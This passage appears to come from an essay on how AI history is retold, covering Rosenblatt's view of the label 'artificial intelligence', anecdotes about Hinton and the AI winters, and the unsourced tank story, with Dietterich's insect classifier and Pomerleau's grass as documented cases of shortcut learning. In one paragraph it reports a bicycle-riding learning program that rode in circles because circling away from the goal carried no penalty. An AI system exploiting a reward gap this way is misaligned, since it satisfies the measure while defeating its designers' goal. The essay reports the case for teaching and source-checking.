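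The appeal of the label "artificial intelligence" has also changed. In 1962 Rosenblatt wrote that his research was not mainly about inventing devices for "artificial intelligence". Dobson considers this largely defensive, because several early AI projects were struggling and Rosenblatt wanted to keep his distance. Historians now place him among the founders of AI. Calling least squares a neural network likewise applies a later label to a much older method. Such labels are useful for pointing out a shared mechanism but mislead when they imply something that was absent, such as training at St George's or neurons in 1805.

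### Stories without a source

Mendon-Plasek observes that familiar anecdotes "do work for the people who repeat them". Even a true anecdote can survive mainly because of its moral. The story that Geoffrey Hinton could not find a job because he worked on neural networks encourages young researchers to persist. People who blame the "AI winters", the periods when funding collapsed, on researchers' exaggerated promises are recommending modesty. Those who blame a reorganization at the Defense Department draw attention to how much the field depended on one funder.

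A reader who has the source can see what a retelling has changed. Wiblin and Harris advertise ten "Hollywood-worthy" stories from their interview, including one about a bicycle-riding program that found it could do better by riding in circles "as quickly as possible". In Randløv and Alstrøm's explanation, the program circled because it was not penalized for riding away from the goal, and speed played no part. The short version leaves out the one fact a designer could use, but anyone can recover it from their 1998 paper. The tank story has no such paper, so its tellers can change any detail, including which pictures were sunny.

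The tank story may still be worth teaching. Invented examples, such as the bank with blue application forms, are a normal part of teaching. The tank story shows students why held-out pictures from the same batch cannot expose a shortcut, and that reasoning is valid whether or not the story is true. It is also easy to remember. When Dietterich's insect classifier turned out to rely on bubbles, he recognized his own mistake in the story.

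Dietterich's experience also suggests that knowing the story offers little protection, since it apparently did not stop his group from making the mistake. An unproven story is not evidence of how common or harmful shortcuts are, and a listener who later learns that it has no source may dismiss the real problem too.

A teacher could avoid some of this by calling the story a legend, but such warnings are easily lost. Hubert Dreyfus published the story both with and without that word in the same year. A teacher can use Dietterich's bubbles and Pomerleau's grass to give the same lesson about shortcuts, and for both there is an account of how the researchers found the cause. The tank story is better suited to a lesson on checking sources, in which students try to find a version from before 1992.
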